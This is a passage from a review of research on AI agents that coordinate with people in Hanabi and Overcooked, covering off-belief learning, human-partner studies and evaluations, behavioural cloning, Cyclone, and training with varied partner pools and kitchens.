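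Lucas and Allen then tested 128 Hanabi agents from nine training methods in nearly 41 million games. Their best Any-Play agents averaged 14.2 out of 25 points with partners from other methods, the highest of the nine. Otherwise identical agents without Any-Play averaged 13.1, as did Other-Play agents. Any-Play therefore raised scores with these partners by about one point, but it lowered self-play scores by 1.6. When the partners came only from methods not designed for playing with unfamiliar partners, Any-Play's lead grew, but its best agents averaged only 7.4 points.

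### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning trains an agent to play without conventions, whereas Any-Play prepares it for many. At each turn the agent assumes that its partner made all earlier moves at random, but that both of them will play well from now on. A hint given at random conveys only its literal content, so in the earlier example Ben would keep his red card in his hand.

The assumption about the future matters as much as the one about the past. Suppose Alice, in the game with the cat and the dog, expected Bob to go on acting at random. Lifting the barrier would waste 5 points, because Bob would ignore what he saw, so she would leave with 1 point. An off-belief Alice instead expects Bob to treat her signals as noise but otherwise to play well. If she sends a signal, Bob expects to gain nothing on average from guessing and leaves for half a point. She therefore lifts the barrier,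 because Bob then guesses correctly and they earn 5.

In symbols, call the random policy π₀ and the policy the agent is learning π₁. The value of a move a is

Q(a) = E[ r(s, a) + V₁(s′) ], with s drawn from B₀.

B₀ is what the agent would believe about the hidden cards if π₀ had made every earlier move, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and V₁(s′) is the expected return if everyone follows π₁ from the resulting situation s′. The policy π₁ gives higher probability to moves with higher Q.

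Hu and colleagues proved, by working backwards from the end of the game, that this procedure has only one solution. The belief B₀ is fixed, so the value of each move depends only on later moves, whose values are already known. Two teams that run the method independently should therefore arrive at the same policy rather than develop private codes. Other-Play does not guarantee this, and it needs a list of the game's symmetries in advance.

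To apply the idea to Hanabi, the researchers trained a neural network to predict a player's own hand from the history of a game between random players. Then, whenever the training program evaluated a move, it replaced the player's real hand with one drawn from these predictions and continued the game from there. A convention could not help, because the cards it referred to were usually no longer in the hand.

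The resulting agent, called level 1, averaged 20.9 points in self-play, surprisingly high for an agent that uses no conventions. The researchers then repeated the procedure with level 1 in place of the random policy. A level-2 agent interprets earlier moves as if a level-1 partner had made them. Such a partner shares facts that a literal-minded player can use, so a level-2 Ben would think his red card more likely to be useful. Each further level interprets moves as if the level below it had made them. Level 4 averaged 24.1 points in self-play and 23.8 with separately trained partners.

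By 2022, two tests had produced conflicting forecasts of how well off-belief agents would play with people. Hu and colleagues had paired their agents with a clone, a model that copied moves from human games on Board Game Arena. Other-Play averaged 8.6 points with the clone, off-belief level 1 averaged 13.6 and level 4 averaged 16.8. The researchers concluded that off-belief agents would probably do much better than Other-Play with real people. In Lucas and Allen's test, however, off-belief agents averaged only 5.2 points with partners from other algorithms, the lowest score of the nine methods.

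### The 2025 study

In 2025, Siu and colleagues, again including Allen, tested the forecasts with eight agents and 241 people, more than eight times as many people as in 2021. The agents were Other-Play, Any-Play, off-belief levels 1, 2 and 4, the rule-based SmartBot, a weaker rule-based agent called HolmesBot, and an agent that chose its moves at random. Each participant played four games online with one agent and four with another, without knowing which they were. The first game with each agent was for practice. Participants earned $5 plus a dollar for each point of their average score.

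After each block, participants rated their agreement with eight statements. The researchers added up six of these ratings and put the total on a scale from 0 to 35 as a teamwork rating. The six statements covered good teamwork, mutual understanding, trust, predictability and whether the team would do well in a future game.

The off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, so people can prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one. The 2021 experiment had left that question open. People rated Other-Play and Any-Play low, and the random agent lowest. SmartBot's ratings were comparable to Other-Play's. This contradicts the 2021 result less than it seems to, because people's preference for SmartBot had been clearest when they compared the two agents directly.

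The researchers also had the agents play with each other and with other machines, 125 games per pairing, and computed measures that needed no people. Besides scores, they used two measures from information theory:

- Action diversity is the entropy of an agent's moves, −Σ p log p, where p is how often it makes each of the 20 possible moves. It is zero for an agent that always makes the same move and highest for one that makes all 20 equally often.
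- Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one player's move and the partner's next move. It is zero if the first move says nothing about the second.

They also counted dominated moves, which are worse than some available alternative whatever the partner does, such as discarding a card that the hints already show can go on a stack, or playing a card that the hints show can't. The opposite, a dominant move, is to play a card that clearly fits. People can easily recognise these moves because they only need to look one turn ahead.

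The correlations between these measures and the teamwork rating were as follows. The researchers calculated them with and without the random agent, because its extreme values can create or hide a trend.

| Measure | With random agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play within one algorithm (learned agents only) | – | 0.23 |
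| Cross-play between algorithms | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Action diversity | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Instantaneous coordination | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a clearly playable card | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a clearly unplayable card | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Playing a clearly playable card | 0.42 | 0.17 |

None of these correlations is strong. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in ratings, and one of 0.20 for about 4%. Siu and colleagues could not find a strong predictor even in a game as restricted as Hanabi, so they infer that a general-purpose reward for training good partners is unlikely to exist. They recommend a reward that combines several measures.

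### What eight agents can show

The study counts against Lucas and Allen's hypothesis. Other-Play and Any-Play scored highest when paired with agents trained by other algorithms, at 16.4 and 16.1, but people rated both poorly. A few such cases are enough to show that a measure is unreliable.

The score depends on which other agents are in the pool, as Lucas and Allen had warned. Any-Play led in 2022, but Other-Play scored slightly higher in 2025. The off-belief agents rose from 5.2 points to between 12.5 and 14.8, possibly because the 2025 pool contained several levels of off-belief agent that helped one another. But the hypothesis also fails with the 2022 pool, where the off-belief agents that people later liked came last.

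The evidence that other measures are better is much weaker. The 241 participants gave 482 ratings, but each machine-only measure has one value per agent, which makes only eight values, or seven without the random agent. A small p-value shows that people rated some agents higher than others, but not which of the agents' many differences was responsible.

Three of the seven remaining agents are also versions of the same design, off-belief learning. They have the three highest values for action diversity and the three lowest for instantaneous coordination, so both measures separate them perfectly from the other four. Any other trait peculiar to off-belief learning, such as its literal reading of hints, would do the same. People may have liked these agents for their varied moves, or for something else that happened to go with variety. Siu and colleagues doubt that action diversity matters everywhere.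 In a factory, for instance, people might want a partner that always does the same thing.

The researchers fitted a curve to instantaneous coordination and straight lines to the other measures. They reasoned that too little coordination from one move to the next is bad, but too much may get in the way of longer plans. The choice still gives instantaneous coordination a further advantage over the other measures, because a curve can fit seven values more easily than a line can.

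Siu and colleagues write that an agent's average score with other machines predicts its rating better than its score with people does, but for self-play that holds only if the random agent is included. Without it, the figure for self-play drops to 0.17, below the 0.20 for the score with people. Cross-play within one algorithm reaches 0.23, but on a smaller set of agents that leaves out all the rule-based ones. The best-liked learned agents in 2025, the off-belief agents, also scored higher with people than Other-Play and Any-Play did. In the 2021 study, by contrast, some people had firmly rejected the partner with whom they scored more.

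Siu and colleagues report that a 1% increase in discards of clearly playable cards, a type of dominated move, causes the teamwork rating to fall by 9 points, about a quarter of the scale. That figure comes from extending a line to twice the range of the data, since no agent except the random one made this mistake in more than 0.5% of its turns. Within that range, the line falls by about 4.5 points from the best agent to the worst. The random agent made the mistake in 4.1% of its turns, and the same line would put its rating 37 points below that of an agent that never did, which is more than the whole scale. With the random agent in the data, the estimate shrinks to 2.5 points for each 1%. "Causes" is also too strong a word, because this is a correlation across a handful of agents.

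Such trends can easily change with the choice of agents. Across all eight agents, those that played clearly unplayable cards more often received *higher* ratings. This happened because the random agent and HolmesBot lost their games so early that they seldom had enough hints to identify a card as unplayable. When the researchers removed both, the correlation became negative (−0.16).

Participants could press a button marked "Partner's Last Move was Questionable" at any time. These presses are better evidence than the correlations that such moves annoy people, because they link a person's reaction to a particular move. Of the presses that followed a play by the agent, 43% were for a clearly unplayable card, and of those that followed a discard, 13% were for a clearly playable one. When the agents played with other machines, none except the random agent made either mistake on more than 1.2%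 of turns. Measuring how strong people's reaction is would also require knowing how often the agents made these mistakes in the games with people. More than half of the presses after a play were about something else, so removing dominated moves would not remove everything that people find questionable.

It might also remove some good moves. Siu and colleagues mention the program AlphaGo's 37th move in a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a mistake at first but turned out to be decisive. An opponent can make such a move without explaining it, but a teammate that does so may lose its partner's trust. Siu and colleagues suggest either training agents to avoid moves that look dominated or telling people about them beforehand. The choice would be harder in missile defence or surgery than in Hanabi, because giving up a better move to keep a partner's trust could have serious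 consequences.

The study also does not show whether experts judge agents like Other-Play more harshly than novices do, as they did in 2021. The 2025 sample included 93 people who rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher out of 7, but Siu and colleagues left analysing experienced players separately to future work.

### Better ratings

More agents would help, but researchers can combine agents from different experiments only if they ask people the same questions in each one. Siu and colleagues changed their questions between 2021 and 2025. In 2026, Attig and colleagues published two questionnaires for general use, which they tested on 409 people in three studies. One was their Hanabi experiment with 94 students. In another, 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, and in the third, 133 electric car drivers rated a route planner.

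The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, for example that it "made clear what it wanted to achieve". The researchers derived them from eight properties of a good agent that Matthew Johnson and two colleagues had set out, among them observability and directability. People answered the statements very consistently (Cronbach's alpha was between 0.90 and 0.96, where 1 is the maximum). Because the statements correspond to particular properties, a developer can also use low ratings to work out what to fix. An agent might do well on communication but badly on predictability. Researchers can use a version for human partners to compare an agent with a person on the same scale, which Siu and colleagues' studies did not do.

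The other questionnaire, the Teaming Perception Scale, has respondents rate the team as a whole, their partner's contribution and their own. The ratings of their own contribution worked badly in Hanabi. Students rated themselves at 4.5 out of 6 with a human partner, 4.7 with the rule-based agent and 4.6 with the learned one, while their rating of the team fell from 4.7 to 4.4 to 2.8. Apparently they considered themselves good teammates whoever they played with. Attig and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because Hanabi players cannot avoid cooperating, and they advise using this part of the questionnaire with caution.

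It is also unclear how far perceived cooperation differs from perceived skill. In the Hanabi games, ratings of a partner's cooperativity and competence were closely related, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.84. A partner that plays badly will seem uncooperative to most people, and the questionnaire may not separate the two faults. Attig and colleagues have not yet compared the ratings with objective results such as scores or errors, a comparison they recommend as a next step. Until someone makes it, a high rating shows that people found an agent cooperative, but not that the team performed well.

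### Copies of people as test partners

Of the two forecasts made before the 2025 study, the one based on the clone was right. This is only one case, and it concerned scores rather than ratings, but it suggests that a test partner that imitates people may be more informative than a large pool of machines that don't. To build such a partner, someone must first collect human games.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stronger partners of this kind. They trained models to copy players' moves in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the site hanab.live. A pure copy tends to go wrong in situations that its human examples don't cover, so they trained the models further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the human style. Other researchers have to register an experiment in advance and play 1,000 games with the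 finished partners through a server, rather than download them, which makes it harder to tune an agent to the test.

These partners resemble players who follow the conventions of the hanab.live community, as everyone in the data did. Teams averaged 23.4 points in the two-player games that the researchers released. An agent that does well with such partners might still confuse a beginner. The test also measures only scores, so it can't show whether people would enjoy playing with the agent.

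Human games can be used to train agents as well as to test them. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports that two agents trained with human data did better with unfamiliar human partners than experts with over 500 hours of play did. The experts did clearly better than the agents when paired with other experts, though the groups were small. Siu and colleagues could not include these agents in their study because the developers had not released them. Siu and colleagues also doubt that a model can learn everything about human partners from human games. People who lose trust in a machine may put in less effort or change their strategy, as some participants did in 2021 when they gave up on Other-Play. Records of games between people probably contain little of this behaviour.

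## Agents trained on copies of people: Overcooked in 2019 and Cyclone in 2021

Developers can also prepare an agent for people by training it with a model that imitates them. In the earlier notation, they replace the unknown human policy H with this clone, C, and train the agent to maximise J(A, C). The resulting agent is called a best response to the clone, and it will suit people only to the extent that the clone resembles them.

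### Overcooked

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduces a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, designed to make coordination difficult. Two cooks move around a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of them. Unlike Hanabi players, both cooks can see everything, but they have to divide the work and keep out of each other's way.

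The researchers used five kitchens:

- Cramped Room is so small that the players easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each player a better position for part of the work, such as fetching onions or delivering soup.
- Coordination Ring is a loop in which the players block each other unless they agree on a direction.
- Forced Coordination places the players so that neither can serve a soup alone.
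- Counter Circuit rewards passing onions across a counter, which is quicker than carrying them around it.

### Building the clone and its partner

Behavioural cloning turns imitation into a prediction problem. Each moment of a recorded game supplies an example, consisting of a situation s and the action a that the person took. The training program adjusts a neural network π to minimise

L = −Σ log π(a | s),

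summed over all examples. The sum is small when the network gave a high probability to what people did. The game's score plays no part, so the clone copies mistakes as readily as good moves.

Carroll and colleagues recorded games played by pairs of people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They discarded games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could have earned alone, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen. This is very little data for a neural network, so they gave the network a hand-made summary of the situation, which included details such as where the nearest onion was. They then split the games into two sets and trained a clone on each. One clone became the agent's training partner, and the other stood in for a person in tests.

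The agent trained by reinforcement learning with the first clone as its partner. Agents that started with a competent clone often let it do all the cooking, since both players received the reward. In every kitchen except Forced Coordination, the researchers therefore began with self-play, pairing the agent with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced that copy with the clone.

### Results with people

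In simulation, self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves but far worse with the second clone. The clone-trained agent did much better with that clone. Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one of three agents: the clone-trained agent, a self-play agent, or an agent from a small population that had trained together. The clone-trained agent's teams scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other agents' teams in the remaining two. Its overall lead was statistically significant (p = 0.01 against self-play and below 0.01 against the population-trained agent). In some cases, a person paired with the clone-trained agent outscored two people playing together.

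The lead over self-play depends on which games are counted. The researchers removed 41 games that were either incomplete or uncooperative, meaning that people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see when it would fail. With the uncooperative games included, the lead narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). Removing them makes sense for measuring cooperation, but some real users can also be expected to test a new machine's limits.

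The advantage was also smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed it by adapting. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving counter even when a person stood in the way. People learned to move aside, whereas the clone could not learn during a game. The self-play agent's habits in Asymmetric Advantages were harder to work around. It used only the top pot and waited for the person to deliver the soup from it, while the person was busy filling the bottom one. The clone-trained agent used both pots. These are impressions from watching games, and the researchers call them speculation.

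The clone may have helped because it resembled people, or it may just have been erratic and so exposed the agent to more situations than self-play does. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely, because agents trained in a population and a planning program should both have coped with unfamiliar situations, yet both had the same trouble.

Later work makes the explanation more plausible. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten self-play agents separately for each kitchen. In Counter Circuit, the agents averaged 163 points with their own copies and 59 with one another. The researchers then repeated the training, but started each practice game from a situation that had arisen when different agents played together. The agents still practised only with copies of themselves, yet their average with one another rose to 140. In Forced Coordination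 it rose from 138 to 193, close to the self-play score of 200. Most of the failures therefore came from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions. No people took part, so this doesn't prove that human data are unnecessary, but a clone of a human player may be useful largely because its mistakes expose the agent to unfamiliar situations during training.

Even so, the 2019 clones did not leave kitchens messy enough to prepare agents for human partners. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll's team had put online, including the clone-trained ones. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents sometimes stood in a corner or repeatedly picked up and put down the same onion. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tested the clone-based method with 114 people, and it did worse than a method that uses no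 human data. However, they had recorded only five games per kitchen to make their clones.

### Cyclone

Nick Kantack of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built a clone that had much less to learn. His agent, Cyclone, won the laboratory's internal contest in 2021 for agents that could play Hanabi with people. An article by Johns Hopkins APL gives medical diagnosis and operating missiles in battle as examples of work where such teamwork matters. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes how Cyclone works.

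Cyclone looks one move ahead and values each legal move a by twelve factors:

V(a) = w₁h₁(a) + w₂h₂(a) + … + w₁₂h₁₂(a).

Most of the factors are events that Hanabi players care about, such as playing a card that fits or discarding one the team can spare. For these, h is the probability that the move causes the event. The weight w is how much the event matters, so changing the weights changes the style of play.

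The earlier example with Ana and Ben shows how a weight can express a convention. Ana's hint singled out one red card, which had a two-in-nine chance of fitting. Kantack's clone gives 1 point for playing a card that fits, −1 for playing one that doesn't, and 3 for playing a card that a hint has singled out. Playing Ben's card is therefore worth 3 + 2/9 − 7/9 ≈ 2.4. Without the 3 points for the convention, it would be worth about −0.6. (The clone might still give a hint first, because it adds half a point to any hint for each token the team holds.)

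To find the clone's weights, Kantack recorded 376 of his own decisions. The program picked four weights, tried each one lower, unchanged and higher, which makes 3⁴ = 81 combinations, and kept the combination that matched most of his decisions. It repeated this with other weights until nothing improved. The finished clone agreed with Kantack 64% of the time, though on the same decisions that had set its weights, so it might agree less often on new ones. (The laboratory's article gives 500 moves and 70%.)

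The same search was then used to find the weights that scored highest when playing with the clone. The resulting agent has a penalty of 5 points for singling out a card that can't be played, where the clone has none, but it gives only 1.5 points for playing a card that its partner has singled out. So it follows the convention more strictly than the clone does and relies less on its partner to follow it. It also discards more readily. Kantack thinks this spares the human partner from discarding, a decision the agent makes better.

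In the contest, 21 people who were not involved in the training each played two games with each of seven agents, whose names the organisers had disguised. Cyclone averaged 16.5 points, about 4 more than an off-belief agent.

### Comparing the 16.5

Kantack calls this the highest average yet reported for an agent with human partners, ahead of Other-Play's 15.8 and close to the 17 he cites for pairs of people on hanab.live. The three figures are not strictly comparable. Other-Play's average would have been far lower if the 45% of games in which its teams lost all their lives had counted as zero, and Kantack does not say how the contest scored such games. The players were also different, and Other-Play's average comes from only 20 games.

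The average score for human pairs depends even more on who is playing. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* reports an average of 15.9 for 235,000 games on Board Game Arena, while the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released from hanab.live average 23.4. The best evidence for Cyclone is its lead within the contest, where every agent played with the same people.

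According to the laboratory's article, Cyclone also outscored teams made up only of people. Kantack's paper supports this with an earlier trial of just two people, who averaged 17 together and more than 20 with Cyclone. The average with Cyclone fell to 16.5 for the contest's players, which shows that results from two people are a poor guide to how others will perform.

### How cloning fails

A clone learns only from situations that people reached, so its errors compound. The released two-player games on hanab.live last about 65 moves. At that length, a clone that makes a sensible move 99% of the time will finish only about half its games without a blunder (0.99⁶⁵ ≈ 0.52). A blunder puts it in a situation that competent people rarely reach, so it has few examples to follow and is more likely to blunder again.

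The clones that Dizdarević and colleagues trained had this problem badly in three-player Hanabi. Even with tens of thousands of human games to learn from, they lost all their lives in 66% to 76% of games with copies of themselves. None of the human games the researchers released scored below 13. The Overcooked clones sometimes walked into each other indefinitely, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a stuck clone move at random.

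An agent that trains with a clone can also learn to exploit the clone's faults. In *Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, a clone of Board Game Arena players averaged 19.7 points when paired with a copy of itself, while an agent trained as a best response to the clone averaged 23.2 points with it. The researchers took such a large gain with a mediocre partner as a sign of overfitting. The recordings don't determine how a clone reacts to an odd signal, so the agent may find signals that happen to work on the clone but would baffle a person. Planning can make this worse. Carroll and colleagues gave a planning program one of their two Overcooked clones as its model of the partner, then tested it with the other clone, and the pair often got stuck in loops.

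Cyclone's clone was also weak because it represented only one person. A player who singles out cards to save them would break its most important assumption. Kantack recommends using several clones of different people. The laboratory later added the moves of 10,000 online players and reports that this significantly improved Cyclone's play with people, but it gives no score. A clone trained on everyone's pooled games tends towards middling skill, however, so the agent gets little practice with strong players.

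Getting data is the hardest problem for missile defence and surgery. The Hanabi clones needed tens to hundreds of thousands of games, which hobbyists had already played online. Even Overcooked researchers rely on the recordings from 2019. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) builds its clones from 12 to 19 of those games per kitchen. Officers intercept few real missiles, and a surgeon's recordings cover only the situations that the surgeon allowed to develop.

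Cyclone suggests that a person can be copied with less data, since 376 decisions were enough to set twelve weights. But someone has to know which factors matter, and experts may not know how much weight they give each one. Kantack first gave the program his own estimates of his weights, and was shocked when the weights derived from the recordings were different and predicted his moves better.

### Keeping the agent close to human play

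One remedy for exploitation is to penalise the agent for moves that people would not make. In *Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, the agent learns to prefer the move with the highest

Q(a) + λ log π(a),

where Q(a) is the score it expects after the move, π(a) is the probability that the clone would make it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used λ = 0.1 in training. Suppose an ordinary hint, which the clone would give half the time, leads to an expected 20.0 points, and a strange one, which it would give once in 10,000 times, leads to 20.3. The penalties are about 0.07 and 0.92, so the totals are 19.93 and 19.38, and the agent gives the ordinary hint. If the strange hint led to 22 points, the agent would still give it.

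The full method also trains the agent with partners of several skill levels and has it search ahead during play to avoid blunders. With 56 people of mixed ability, it averaged 17.2 points, counting lost games as zero. A plain best response to a clone averaged 16.7, which was not significantly different, and human experts who were strangers to the players averaged 14.5. In a second test, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents, and averaged 22.2 with the full agent and 21.2 with the plain one (p = 0.097). The evidence for practising with human-like partners is therefore fairly good, at least where recordings are plentiful, but the evidence for the extra steps is only suggestive. The experiments did not test the penalty separately from the other two steps.

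### Scores with human proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues used a similar penalty to build the test partners for their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. Further training under the penalty cut the share of lost three-player games to about 0.3%. Making the two-player models sturdier also made them somewhat worse at predicting people's moves. They predicted 63%, compared with 66% and 71% for the original clones.

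The challenge limits entrants to data from 1,858 two-player games played by people, to encourage methods that need little data. The researchers' first results follow, with lost games counted as zero.

| Agent | Human games used | Average with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to a clone, outside the limit | 101,096 | 22.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.0 |
| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.4 |
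| Other-Play | none | 13.9 |
| Clone improved under the penalty | 1,858 | 12.8 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.2 |
| Clone alone | 1,858 | 2.1 |

An agent trained as the best response to a clone beat off-belief learning, which uses no human data, only when the clone had learned from the whole collection of games. When the clone had learned from 1,858 games, off-belief learning did better, and most high-stakes fields could not supply even that many.

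Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, replaced the recordings with written instructions. They gave language models a description of the hanab.live community's basic conventions and had them write a Hanabi player in ordinary code. The researchers then trained a neural network in self-play, penalising it for departing from the code's moves. Their best version averaged 21.8 with the proxies, while off-belief agents averaged 19.7 in the same test. With a program that hobbyists had written to follow the conventions, the scores were 22.0 and 5.2. An agent can evidently do well with the proxies and still fail with a partner that follows the community's rules strictly.

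This approach might suit professions that have detailed written procedures but few recordings. However, Chirra and colleagues tested it only with programs, and they warn against treating the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people. Dizdarević and colleagues say games with real people will be the ultimate validation of the proxies.

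## Agents trained with many simulated partners: Overcooked from 2021 to 2026

Cloning a human player requires recordings of people, which most high-stakes fields lack. From 2021, researchers tried to avoid this need by training an agent with a pool of artificial partners that play in different ways. If the pool is varied enough, a person should play like one of the partners the agent trained with. Any-Play applies the same principle to Hanabi, but most of this research has used Overcooked.

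### Fictitious co-play

Strouse and colleagues, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, call their method fictitious co-play. It has four steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point. Because they never meet, they can settle on different conventions, such as which side to pass on.
2. Save three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the version that reached half its final score, and the finished one. This gives 96 partners.
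3. Freeze all 96, so that they learn nothing more.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the pool.

The new agent A therefore maximises its average score with the pool,

(1/96) × [ J(A, P₁) + J(A, P₂) + … + J(A, P₉₆) ].

Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to do all the adapting. If the partners kept learning, they would adapt to it too, as copies do in self-play. The early versions need no extra training, since they are produced on the way to the final ones.

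Including early versions of the partners in training mattered a great deal. An agent trained only with fully trained partners has never had to work around one that stands in the corridor or forgets the plates. Leaving the early versions out of the pool cut the average number of soups delivered from 10.6 to 4.7 with a clone of human players, from 8.6 to 1.0 with partners that moved at random, and from 11.2 to 6.9 with a mixed set of unfamiliar self-play agents. Varying the design of the partners' networks made up for part of the loss but added nothing when the early versions were present. This fits Gessler and colleagues' later finding that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations, because a partly trained partner creates many situations that a fully trained one never would.

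In the test with people, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games online, with the agents and kitchens in random order. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups, and participants preferred it to a self-play agent, an agent from a population that had trained together, and the clone-trained agent. The clone used to train that last agent had learned from very few games.

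People also preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-trained one (p = 0.003). Their scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, so, as in Hanabi, the score did not measure everything people cared about.

The game records suggest why participants may have liked the fictitious co-play agent. In all kitchens but one, it spent more time moving than the other agents did, which probably means it and the person blocked each other less. In kitchens with two pots, it used its favourite pot about 56% of the time, close to the people's 57%, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the participant moved.

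### Making the pool more varied

Different random starting points are a crude source of variety, because separately trained agents can still end up playing in much the same way. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, therefore rewarded the partners for variety while they were training. They averaged the policies of all the agents in the pool into one mean policy π̄ and gave each agent the reward

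r − α log π̄(a | s),

where r is the usual reward and α sets the size of the bonus. An action that the pool rarely takes in a situation earns more. If the agents go left 90% of the time on average, going left adds only 0.1α, while an action they take 5% of the time adds 3α.

This bonus raises the entropy of the mean policy, which is high when the agents differ from one another but also when they all act randomly in the same way. So it doesn't guarantee distinct partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* found that two agents in a pool of this kind behaved almost identically in the Forced Coordination kitchen.

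Zhao and colleagues also changed how often the new agent trains with each partner. When partners are drawn at random, the agent can earn a good average score with the easy ones while neglecting the difficult ones. They ranked partners by how badly the agent scored with them and drew the difficult ones more often, which shifts training towards raising the agent's worst score in the pool. They proved that if some partner in the pool behaves almost exactly like a given person, the agent's worst score in the pool sets a lower bound on its score with that person. The method does not ensure that the pool contains such a partner.

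When paired with a human proxy, this method scored higher than fictitious co-play in all five kitchens, with pools half the size. It also had the highest average score when paired with people recruited on Mechanical Turk, about the same as two people playing together.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) produces variety more deliberately than earlier methods. It trains partners to score badly with one another, so that each has to find a different convention, and adds a safeguard against partners that simply sabotage the game. In its user study, people followed several conventions, and the convention that self-play produces worked well in only half of the situations that depended on one.

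In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead penalise partners for coming near randomly chosen situations. A partner that has to avoid one corner of the kitchen, for example, finds another route. The program gradually stops blocking situations that the task requires, such as picking up a plate, because the agent learns little from partners that can't cook at all. In 60-second games with 40 people, the agent had the highest score in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per delivery.

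It is hard to say which of these methods is best. Kang and colleagues also retested the older methods with separately trained partners. Fictitious co-play beat maximum-entropy training in all four kitchens they discuss, by 140 points to 43 in Forced Coordination, which reverses Zhao and colleagues' result. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so a win in the inventors' own test is modest evidence. All these studies found that training with a varied pool of partners beats plain self-play, so that conclusion is better supported.

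### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Training with a pool of partners in one kitchen does not prepare an agent for another. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained an agent only with copies of itself, but in a different kitchen every game. If J_m(A, A) is the score that agent A and its copy get in kitchen m, training maximises the average of J_m(A, A) over all the kitchens.

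Jha and colleagues use a small game to show why self-play may produce a good partner if the layout changes every game, even though self-play encourages private conventions. Two players start on opposite sides of an open grid and score when they stand on two different green squares. If the squares never move, one self-play agent may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, and another may learn the opposite, so when paired they can head for the same square. An agent trained with a pool of partners can learn to go up if its partner goes down, but it fails if the squares shift slightly. When the squares and starting positions change every game, a self-play agent can't rely on memorised routes and has to look at where the squares are and where its partner is going. Such an agent scored 0.93 with an unfamiliar partner in an arrangement it had never seen, while a perfect partner would score about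 0.96.

Training on varied tasks can therefore replace training with varied partners, because it removes conventions tied to a particular place, much as Other-Play's shuffling removes codes tied to a particular colour. It also exposes the agent to many more situations. But it should have the same weakness as Other-Play, since a general rule such as "always go round clockwise" works in every kitchen and so would not be removed. Jha and colleagues recognised that their agents might all have learned the same rule, so they also paired them with agents trained by other methods, and their agents still did well.

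For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that takes the walls of the five standard kitchens, rotates them and places the pots, onions, plates and serving counters at random. It can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. The researchers excluded the five original kitchens from training and tested the agent in two of them with 80 people, 40 in each.

The cross-environment agent outscored the fictitious co-play agent, even though the latter had trained in the kitchen where it was tested. The cross-environment agent scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes one partner's moves partly random and trains the agent to predict them. Yet people rated the cross-environment agent as the most adaptive and least frustrating partner, and it collided with them least.

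Jha and colleagues think the agent's lower score and better ratings may have the same cause. An agent that gives way to a person will also go along with that person's poor plan. In Overcooked, this means the team serves slightly fewer soups, but in an operating theatre the designers would have to decide when the agent should stop giving way.

The evidence for the method is mixed. In Kang and colleagues' retest, cross-environment agents averaged 52 points with one another in Counter Circuit, compared with 107 for fictitious co-play. In Coordination Ring they were only slightly ahead, at 175 to 166.

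### Cross-Environment Co-Play

The next step was to vary partners and kitchens together, which Jha and colleagues had tried without much success. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity*, published in November 2026, reports that a version called Cross-Environment Co-Play works.

In the first stage, the researchers train a set of agents by self-play, each across many generated kitchens. They save early, middle and late versions of six of them to form the pool. In the second stage, a new agent trains with these frozen partners, again in many kitchens. It maximises

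E[ J_m(A, P) ] − λL,

where E is the average over kitchens m and partners P. L is a penalty for failing to predict what the kitchen will look like one step later:

L = E[ −log p(s′ | history, a) ].

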